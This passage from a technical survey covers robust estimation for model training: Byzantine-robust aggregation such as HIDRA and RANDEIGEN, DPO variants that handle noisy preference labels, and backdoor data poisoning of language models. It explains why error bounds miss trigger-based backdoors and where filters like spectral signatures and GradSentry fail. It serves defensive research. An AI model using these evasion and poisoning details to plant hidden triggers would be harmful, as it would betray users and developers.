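Faster algorithms don't reduce the amount of data required. For a billion parameters and ε = 1%, the usual sample size of order d/ε is 10¹¹ examples. At that size the sampling noise, σ√(d/n), equals the contamination floor of σ√ε = 0.1σ. With only a million examples and gradients that vary equally in every direction, the sampling noise is about 32σ, so an extra error of 0.1σ would hardly matter.

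Real gradients don't vary equally in every direction, so we should use the more general noise term √(V/n), which *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) also gives. This term falls to σ√ε when n is the effective rank divided by ε. For an effective rank of 100 and ε = 0.01, n is 10,000 examples, however many parameters the model has. We could then look for the top direction in a random sample of 10,000 gradients, which would take up 20 terabytes, and score the remaining examples in a single pass.

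This relaxation applies to one average at one setting of the parameters. SEVER needs a single clean set that works at every setting, which keeps a factor of d in its sample size. Filtering a fresh batch at every step avoids this factor. With 10,000 examples per step, 100,000 steps would use a billion examples, which is a hundredth of 10¹¹ but still a thousand times our dataset.

*A spectral least-squares-type method for heavy-tailed corrupted regression with unknown covariance* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2022) gives another way to reduce the minimum sample size for linear regression. Its algorithm uses power iteration and needs on the order of d log d examples regardless of ε, while comparable earlier algorithms needed d/ε. For a billion features and ε = 0.01, this lowers the minimum from 10¹¹ to about 2 × 10¹⁰. The error with n examples is of order √(d/n + ε), so using the smaller sample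 raises it from about 0.14 to 0.24, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the inputs to vary substantially in every direction, so a low effective rank can't reduce the sample size further.

The streaming algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues makes the opposite trade, using little memory but many examples. It passes over the data once and needs memory only slightly above d. Each filter is just a direction and a cutoff, so the algorithm can store its filters and apply them to each example as it arrives. It needs few filters, since their number grows only with powers of log d. But it has to fit each filter on new examples, and the total is of order d²/ε, or 10²⁰ for a billion parameters. Its guarantee covers only oblivious contamination.

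### What happens with too few examples

A spectral filter can do much worse than the plain average if its variance limit ignores sampling noise. Anderson and Phillips tested this on 500-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. They replaced 10% of the points with a tight cluster at a typical distance from the mean. The table shows the distance between the estimate and the true mean.

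| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, standard limit | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected limit | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy filter, standard limit | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy filter, corrected limit | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The standard limit at 10% corruption is a variance of about 1.7. With as many dimensions as points, clean data have a variance of about 4 in some direction purely by chance, so the filters kept deleting until almost nothing was left. The corrected limit is

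(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

which is about 6 for 500 points. The filters then did about as well as an average of the clean points alone, whose expected error is 1.05 for 500 points and 1.67 for 200.

Even with the corrected limit, the spectral filter failed badly on real data. Anderson and Phillips tested it on the vectors that four small language models produce for the word "field" in sentences about farmland, mixed with vectors from sentences about fields of study. The filter probably failed because it assumes equal variance in every direction. The quantum entropy filter's estimate nearly matched the average of the clean vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped the filter once it had deleted twice the expected number of outliers.

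Trimming by distance from a rough first estimate did nearly as well in three of the four models, although it had been no better than the plain average on most of the Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. It did less well on image vectors and on an older type of word vector. This is useful evidence for truncation because the corruption was natural and the vectors came from trained networks. However, the vectors were not gradients, and they had at most 768 dimensions in the language models and 2,048 in the image test.

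### Shortcuts and their price

Filtering only the last layer's gradients reduces the memory and computation needed. If that layer has a million parameters, the table for a million examples shrinks to 2 terabytes. The guarantee then covers only that layer, and an attacker can align the gradients in the other layers. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest a related approach, running SEVER on features that a network has learned for the purpose. They expect it to work best when many roughly independent features predict the answer, but note that the features would first have to be learned from the corrupted data.

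Random projection keeps all layers but replaces each gradient with k random combinations of its entries. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, k of order (log n)/δ² is enough to preserve all distances between n vectors to within a fraction δ. For a million gradients and δ = 10%, k is about 1,400, and the table shrinks from 2 petabytes to about 3 gigabytes.

The projection preserves distances but spreads the total variance V roughly evenly over k directions, so the clean gradients have a variance of about V/k in each. An attack that adds less variance than this no longer dominates the outlier scores, and it can shift the average by about √(εV/k). If the variance is spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, with k = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the shift is about 0.3σ. With a billion parameters and k = 2,000, it is about 70σ, compared with 316σ for a limit on gradient length. If the effective rank is below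 k, V/k is less than σ² and the projection does little harm. The measurements in the previous section make such a low effective rank plausible within a single layer.

Filtering within batches saves memory in a similar way, but sampling noise can hide attacks in a small batch. In a batch of 512 gradients with noise spread evenly across 10,000 parameters, the largest clean variance in any direction is about 29 instead of 1, so the filter's limit has to be at least that high. At ε = 1%, an attack can then shift the average by about 0.5σ in every batch, and shifts in the same direction add up over many steps while sampling noise averages out. The number of corrupted examples also varies, and about 4% of batches contain ten or more, roughly twice the average.

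Another shortcut is to split the coordinates into blocks of perhaps 1,000 and filter each block separately. Each block's average can be off by about σ√ε, and the squares of these errors add up because the blocks are perpendicular. With a million blocks, the total error can reach 1,000 × 0.1σ = 100σ. The total error is also at most of order √(εV), as in the published bound for clipped SGD, because the largest variance within a block can't exceed the block's total variance. For an effective rank of 100, this bound is about 1σ.

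*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) shows that this weakness matters in practice. It studies federated learning, in which many participants compute updates on their own data and a central server averages them. The paper's attack, HIDRA, keeps the corruption within what each block's filter tolerates, and the small errors add up across blocks. With 20% of the updates corrupted, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5%.

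Choudhary and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, a fast robust average would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, which they say takes order d³ time with the best known method. But that is the time for an exact calculation on a full covariance matrix, and they acknowledge that approximate methods take about n²d, which is far less when n is much smaller than d.

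The smallest possible block is a single coordinate. Gaïffas and Merad (2022), in *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent*, estimate one partial derivative with a robust one-dimensional average and update that parameter before estimating the next. They reason that each update can then correct an error in the previous one, whereas errors would accumulate if they combined all d estimates into one gradient. They say their theory hardly explains this benefit. For linear models, updating every parameter once takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient step, because changing one parameter changes each prediction by an easily computed amount, which is not true of neural networks.

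### RANDEIGEN

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) combines random projection with filtering at every step. Kolluri and Saxena, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on HIDRA. The algorithm, RANDEIGEN, takes n vectors and a value for ε, and does not require σ.

1. Project every vector onto k = 100 · ln d random coordinates, which is about 2,070 for a billion parameters.
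2. Use power iteration on the projected vectors to find the top direction v and the variance λ along it.
3. Stop if λ has changed by less than 0.001% since the previous round, if at most (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain, or after 2εn rounds.
4. Delete each vector with probability equal to its distance from the mean along v, divided by the largest such distance, and return to step 2.

The output is the average of the surviving vectors in their original form. The projection happens only once, so many rounds of filtering add little computation. The convergence test in step 3 replaces the usual variance limit, on the assumption that λ stabilizes once the harmful outliers are gone. But with only 100 vectors, deleting even one will usually change λ by more than 0.001%, so the other two rules probably often end the filtering. At ε = 20%, the level in the main results, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so only the limit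 on rounds protects the clean vectors from excessive deletion.

The paper calls robust averages "aggregators" and classifies them as weak if their worst-case error grows with √d and strong if it doesn't. The table gives these errors for clean data with bounded variance. It takes the dependence on ε from Choudhary and colleagues and omits constants and logarithms except in the RANDEIGEN row. Neither paper's table includes the last row.

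| Aggregator | Type | Worst-case error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean of each coordinate, geometric median | weak | σ√(εd) | nd |
| Filtering with a full covariance matrix | strong | σ√ε | εnd³ |
| No-regret (a reweighting method) | strong | σ√ε | (n + d³)d |
| Sum-of-squares (convex optimisation) | strong | σ√ε | polynomial |
| Tukey median | strong | σ√ε | NP-hard |
| RANDEIGEN | strong | σ√20 · (2/ε + 2) | nd |
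| Quantum entropy filter | strong | σ√ε | nd |

Lee and colleagues describe RANDEIGEN as the first strong aggregator to run in nearly linear time, but the 2019 algorithm of Dong and colleagues already did so with a better error bound. The 2018 algorithm also did so for a fixed ε. Both assume a known bound on the variance, so RANDEIGEN is new mainly in not needing one and in being tested on neural networks.

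RANDEIGEN's proven bound is also much weaker than its "strong" label implies. It is independent of d, but it rises as ε falls, from about 116σ at ε = 1/12, the largest value the theorem covers, to about 900σ at ε = 1%. If clean gradients have similar lengths, the bound for clipping at ε = 1%, ε√V, is smaller than 900σ unless the effective rank is above about eight billion. The proof that projection preserves the outlier scores also seems to omit the extra variance of V/k.

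The experimental results are much better than the bound. The main tests used 100 participants for small image classifiers and 20 for BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters. Lee and colleagues count ten attacks, including HIDRA on both kinds of model. The table shows results with 20% of the updates corrupted. The baseline filter works in blocks of 1,000 coordinates.

| Attack and measure | No defence | Block-wise filter | RANDEIGEN |
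|---|---|---|---|
| HIDRA on MNIST digits, accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HIDRA on BERT, accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Word-embedding backdoor on BERT, attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Targeted attack on MNIST, attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |

In ordinary centralised training, RANDEIGEN reduced the success rates of two data-poisoning attacks from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 92.5% on BERT and not at all on the two image tasks. Lee and colleagues say that the version of HIDRA they tested overfits to the fixed variance limits of earlier filters, which partly explains RANDEIGEN's success against it. They did not test an attack designed for RANDEIGEN.

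RANDEIGEN was about 15 times as fast as the older filter in 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast in about 9,000. These speed-ups depend on the older filter forming a full covariance matrix for each block. With 100 vectors, computing the exact top direction from their pairwise dot products would take less than a tenth of the arithmetic in RANDEIGEN's projection. On the image tasks, RANDEIGEN took about 2.5 seconds per step, while a plain average took less than 0.01 seconds.

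The experiments also don't show whether stopping these attacks required a spectral method. Lee and colleagues note that corrupted gradients are often much longer than clean ones, as their plots of several attacks show. Limiting gradient length might have stopped many of these attacks, but the comparison included neither clipping nor trimming.

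## Language models: noisy preference labels and hidden triggers

The contamination model is hard to apply to language models both when ε is large and when it is very small. In preference data, where people choose the better of two answers, a quarter or more of the choices may be wrong, while SEVER's theorem covers ε only up to about 3%. A backdoor can need so few planted documents that ε is close to one in a million. The error bounds are then tiny, but they don't rule out a harmful backdoor.

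### Direct preference optimisation

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one an annotator preferred. The older way to use it is to train a reward model that predicts the choices, then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the margin is

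g = β · [log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))]

where π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer a, π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, and β is a setting. The model predicts the label with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the loss is −log p.

As in logistic regression, each pair pushes the model towards its preferred answer with a weight of 1 − p. Before training, every margin is zero and every pair has weight ½. Later, if a correctly labelled pair has p = 0.99, the same pair with its label reversed would have p = 0.01 and 99 times the weight.

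*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. It also cites a finding that raising label noise by ten percentage points can lower a model's win rate against other models by tens of points.

### Guarantees against an adversary

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds for an attacker who inspects the dataset and can change both the answers and the labels in up to εn pairs. This is the strong adversary, since the attacker sees the data and can overwrite clean pairs, although they call it Huber contamination.

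In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Learning from comparisons then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. When the comparisons cover the feature space well, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Estimate the covariance of the differences robustly, and rescale them to have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Run a spectral filter on the rescaled differences.
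3. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood.
4. Use the fitted reward in a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corruption.

The first three steps follow Awasthi and colleagues' procedure for corrupted inputs, so the guarantee for trimming again depends on a spectral filter.

The bounds limit how much reward the learned policy (the rule for choosing answers) loses compared with a target policy. They depend on which features the comparisons cover. If only 0.5% of the comparisons bear on some feature, an adversary with ε = 1% can rewrite every one of those. The table shows only how the bounds depend on ε.

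| What the comparisons cover | Order of the loss in reward | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| every direction of the feature space | ε · e^√log(1/ε) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| the directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| the same, plus a condition on the target's average features | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The √ε bound also grows as H²d^(3/2), where H is the number of steps in the task and d the number of features. For one step and 100 features, this factor is 1,000, so at ε = 1% the bound is about 100, ignoring constants. The paper's limits on features and rewards already keep any policy from losing more than about 20, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.04%. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations on a grid world and left language models to future work.

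### Labels that flip at random

Most methods for language models assume a much milder kind of corruption, in which annotators' choices get reversed at some rate below one half. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is a recent example. If people prefer answer a with probability q and each label flips with probability ε, the dataset shows a as the winner with probability

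ε + (1 − 2ε)q

At ε = 40% and q = 90%, this is 58%. Random flips weaken every preference but never reverse a majority. With plenty of data, DPO would learn a margin of about 0.32 for this pair instead of 2.2.

If we know ε, we can correct the loss exactly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several corrections, including one called rDPO. Write ℓ for the loss with the given label and ℓ′ for the loss with the label reversed. Then rDPO minimises

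[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels, so with enough data the effect of the flips disappears at any ε below one half. No method can achieve this against an adversary who chooses which pairs to flip. But the correction magnifies sampling noise, because it estimates a small quantity as the difference between two large ones. At ε = 40%, for example, the formula becomes 3ℓ − 2ℓ′.

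### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, take a different approach, which doesn't require ε. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces −log p with a bounded loss. At its default setting, γ = 2, the loss for one pair is

2p³ − 3p²

This is −1 when the model fits the label perfectly and 0 when it gives the label zero probability. The pair's weight in the gradient is 6p²(1 − p)², which goes to zero as p does. Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence eventually falls to zero as it becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that ordinary DPO and four of its variants, including rDPO, do not. The method resembles trimming by loss, but with a gradual cutoff.

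The proof concerns how fast the learned parameters change as ε rises from zero, so it doesn't bound the error at ε = 40%. For heavy contamination, the method relies on the assumption that a correct model would give the flipped labels almost no probability. This is plausible for careless clicks on clear-cut pairs, but not for close calls. If a correct model gives one answer a 55% chance of winning, both possible labels for that pair have the same weight in Hölder-DPO. A bias that tips many close calls the same way, such as a preference for longer answers, would therefore carry over into the trained model.

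The method did well in tests with randomly flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset, trained two models, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with reference answers.

| Model | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | 58.0% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 63.1% |
| NeMo, 12 billion parameters | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% | 64.7% |

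Dr. DPO is an earlier variant that optimises for an unfavourable reweighting of the data. On a smaller task, writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 Large, Hölder-DPO also had the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate ε, which most of the methods in earlier sections need from the user. On the film reviews, the estimates were accurate when up to 20% of the labels were flipped, then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the pairs it marked as wrong were mislabelled. Setting γ = 6 raised the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the marked pairs were mislabelled. A user who doesn't know ε can't tell which setting gives the better estimate.

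Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences, without flipping any labels themselves, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Deleting the suspicious pairs and retraining improved every method they tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the deleted pairs, both answers complied with a request that a model ought to refuse. Such pairs have no good ranking, but deleting them also removes some of the examples of harmful requests.

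### Winsorised DPO and RE-PO

Winsorising means pulling extreme values in to a cutoff instead of deleting them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, apply it to the losses in DPO. *PORT* (2026), another paper on preference optimisation, cites the method under its original name, winsorised DPO. In each batch, the 70th percentile of the losses serves as a cutoff τ, and any higher loss ℓ becomes

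(1 − λ)ℓ + λτ

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for losses further above the cutoff. This shrinks the pair's gradient by a factor of about 1 − λ, so difficult pairs with correct labels keep some influence. After the first 30% of training, the method also blends in the reversed label for the few pairs that fit worst.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a safety dataset with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the share of its answers that an automatic judge classed as unsafe.

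| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | Winsorised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

The method's advantage over DPO is 44 percentage points with no added label flips and 47 with 30% flipped, so tolerance of the added flips explains little of it. The method may be reducing the effect of errors already in the dataset, or it may train better on clean pairs. The comparison with Dr. DPO is more informative about flips, since that gap grows from 4 points to 10. When Liu and colleagues tested the method's two parts separately, capping the losses helped more than blending in reversed labels. They give no error bound in terms of ε.

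RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, estimates how likely each label is to be correct. It gives every annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct, and alternates between two steps.

1. Use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each label is correct: w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Update the model with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), and move each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels.

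With η = 90%, a label that the model assigns a probability of 10% is as likely to be wrong as right. For the DPO loss, the pair's weight is w − p, which stays positive as long as η is above one half, so RE-PO nearly ignores a suspicious label but doesn't reverse it. Cao and colleagues write instead that when w is small, the loss turns the model towards the opposite label.

The table compares the weights that three methods give to a label, with γ = 2 for Hölder-DPO and η = 90% for RE-PO. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate can rescale a whole column.

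| Probability the model gives to the label | DPO | Hölder-DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match people's real preferences. This assumes that much of the problem is already solved, but the estimates also closely matched the true reliabilities when the researchers added noise to a small model's training data.

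On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% and 39.3%, so it did worse than ordinary DPO on Llama. These runs added no label flips to the data. RE-PO's gain on Mistral depends on the starting value of η. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, while the other three that Cao and colleagues tried gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. On a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO's gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

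### Flips that someone chooses

Of these methods, only Mandal and colleagues' has a guarantee against an adversary who picks the pairs. Hölder-DPO and RE-PO assume that labels flip, and winsorised DPO was tested on labels flipped at random.

Suppose 1% of the pairs concern one topic. Random flips at a rate of 25% leave three quarters of those labels correct. An adversary with a budget of 1% can reverse every label on that topic, and the reversed labels agree with one another. A model that learns the reversed labels gives them a high probability, so all three methods treat them as reliable. RE-PO has a single reliability for each annotator, so one who lies only about this topic would still look trustworthy. The strongest bound of Mandal and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it requires the features to vary in every direction by more than the adversary's budget could account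 for.

### Backdoors and the √ε bound

Reversing the labels on 1% of the preference pairs may change the average loss only slightly, and a backdoor can change it far less.

Souly and colleagues trained their 72 models on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. The 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Similarly, when they increased the clean fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models performed normally on standard tests.

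The contamination model measures corruption as a fraction, so the same attack looks less and less serious as the dataset grows. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. For the largest run,

ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and √ε ≈ 0.0013

For the largest model, a method that achieved the σ√ε bound would keep the average gradient within about 0.0013σ of the clean one, ignoring constants. For the 600-million-parameter model, ε is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the bound is 0.0059σ. The bound is more than four times as tight for the largest model as for the smallest, yet the backdoor works equally well in both.

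There is no contradiction, because the bound is on the average loss over clean data. If one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that document by 10 per token, the average loss rises by about 10⁻⁸. A model could therefore satisfy any of the bounds in this field and still produce gibberish every time someone typed the trigger. This is an inference from what the bounds measure, not a published theorem, and it applies to both SEVER and truncation.

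The theoretical versions of both methods would probably have no effect on the planted documents. The planted gradients would have to extend σ/√ε ≈ 790σ along a shared direction to add σ² to the variance along it. If the effective rank is 100, a typical clean gradient has length 10σ, so the planted gradients could be 79 times as long and still pass SEVER's variance test. The threshold in the theorem for clipped SGD, of order √(V/ε), would be about 7,900σ, so clipping would hardly ever shorten a gradient.

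A more basic obstacle to a bound that covers triggered inputs is that practically every training document containing the trigger is poisoned, so the corrupted fraction on those inputs is close to 100%, far above the limit of one half. A defence has to use other information, such as how the model behaves on similar inputs without the trigger. More clean training might also help. It slowly weakened a related backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

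### Looking for planted examples by loss

Even without a guarantee, a filter can catch planted examples that happen to look unusual, as the gibberish documents probably do. A model can't predict tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so its loss on them is about 12 per token, several times its loss on ordinary text. Trimming by loss might therefore have removed these documents, but Souly and colleagues left testing such defences to future work.

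Other planted examples are easy for the model to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters on poisoned fine-tuning data for three tasks. After two passes through the data, the poisoned examples had lower losses than the clean ones. The probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one was 0.029 for one task and 0.000 for the other two, compared with 0.5 by chance. Trimming by loss would have discarded almost only clean examples, as it did in the regression with the corrupted point at x = 100.

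The other filter used GPT-2 to flag inputs with improbable wording. With false alarms limited to 5%, it found 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task, a set of exam questions.

On these three tasks, discarding the examples with the lowest losses would have worked almost perfectly. But a defender would have had to know that in advance, and the same rule would have kept all the gibberish documents. The examples with the lowest losses are also normally the ones a model has learned best.

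### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry proposed the spectral signatures defence in 2018, and the 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* still gives it as an example of how to remove poisoned training data. The method applies the spectral filter's score to embeddings, the vectors that a trained network computes for each input in a late layer. An embedding typically has thousands of entries, while a full gradient has billions, so this largely removes the storage problem that limits SEVER.

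Hopkins and colleagues explain that this can work because late layers represent what an input means. If poisoned examples differ in meaning from the clean examples around them, their embeddings shift in a shared direction, which the filter detects.

The filter's guarantee doesn't carry over, because the network that computes the embeddings was trained on the poisoned data. The network's final layer acts only on the embedding. If training has given triggered inputs the same embeddings as ordinary inputs for which the attacker's chosen output is correct, the final layer produces that output and the filter can't distinguish the two groups. Hopkins and colleagues describe defence against attacks that distort the embedding as an open problem. RANDEIGEN, which instead filters gradients at every step, reduced the success of several backdoors, but its theorem also covers only the average gradient.

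The rarity of poisoned examples is a separate problem. When they make up 10% of a fine-tuning dataset, a shift of about 3σ along a shared direction doubles the variance in that direction. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, doubling the variance takes a shift of about 790σ.

### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) scores each example on its own, so rarity affects its scores less. It uses the gradient for the model's output matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. For a single example, this gradient is itself a matrix. GradSentry processes each example as follows.

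1. Compute the gradient for the output matrix, and keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, and divide them by their sum to get shares s₁, …, s₁₆.
3. Compute the spectral entropy, −(s₁ log s₁ + … + s₁₆ log s₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. If eight are equal and the rest are zero, it is 0.75. GradSentry looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and discards the examples above the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cutoff of 0.7.

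The method is closer to trimming than to SEVER, despite the name of its score, because it decomposes each example's gradient separately, reduces the result to one number and applies a cutoff.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples and four kinds of backdoor. With 10% of the examples poisoned, it found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attacks' success rate after fine-tuning fell to zero. Recall stayed at 100% when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method diluted the planted text with ordinary content.

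GradSentry's false alarms varied by dataset. On WebQA, a set of web questions, 42% to 46% of the examples it discarded were clean. On entirely clean data, it kept 89% of WebQA and over 99% of each of the other three datasets.

The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and stores one score for each. It filtered a whole dataset in 99 to 209 seconds, while the best earlier method, which clusters the gradients, took 194 to 584 seconds.

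Zhao and colleagues give no guarantee. They explain the results by saying that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one has to teach both the task and the link between trigger and response. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. The gradient for the output matrix is a sum of one term per token, and each term has a single non-zero singular value. If the loss counts only the answer, the gradient for an answer of T tokens has at most T non-zero singular values, and its score can't exceed log T / log 16. For eight tokens that limit is 0.75, and the best cutoffs on three of the four datasets were between 0.749 and 0.759. The filter would then keep answers shorter than eight tokens, whatever they contained. All the attacks added the same extra phrase to the answer, which made the poisoned answers longer. A test with clean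 and poisoned answers of equal length would show how much of the accuracy comes from length.

GradSentry's automatic cutoff would fail on pretraining data like that of Souly and colleagues. Their largest run used 260 billion tokens, which would make 130 million examples of 2,000 tokens each, and 250 poisoned documents among that many would not form a visible second peak in the scores. Ordinary documents with thousands of tokens might also have high scores. Computation would be a smaller obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one processor would take 30 to 75 days to score them all, or somewhat more because they are longer than the question-answer pairs in the tests. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pretraining needs further investigation.
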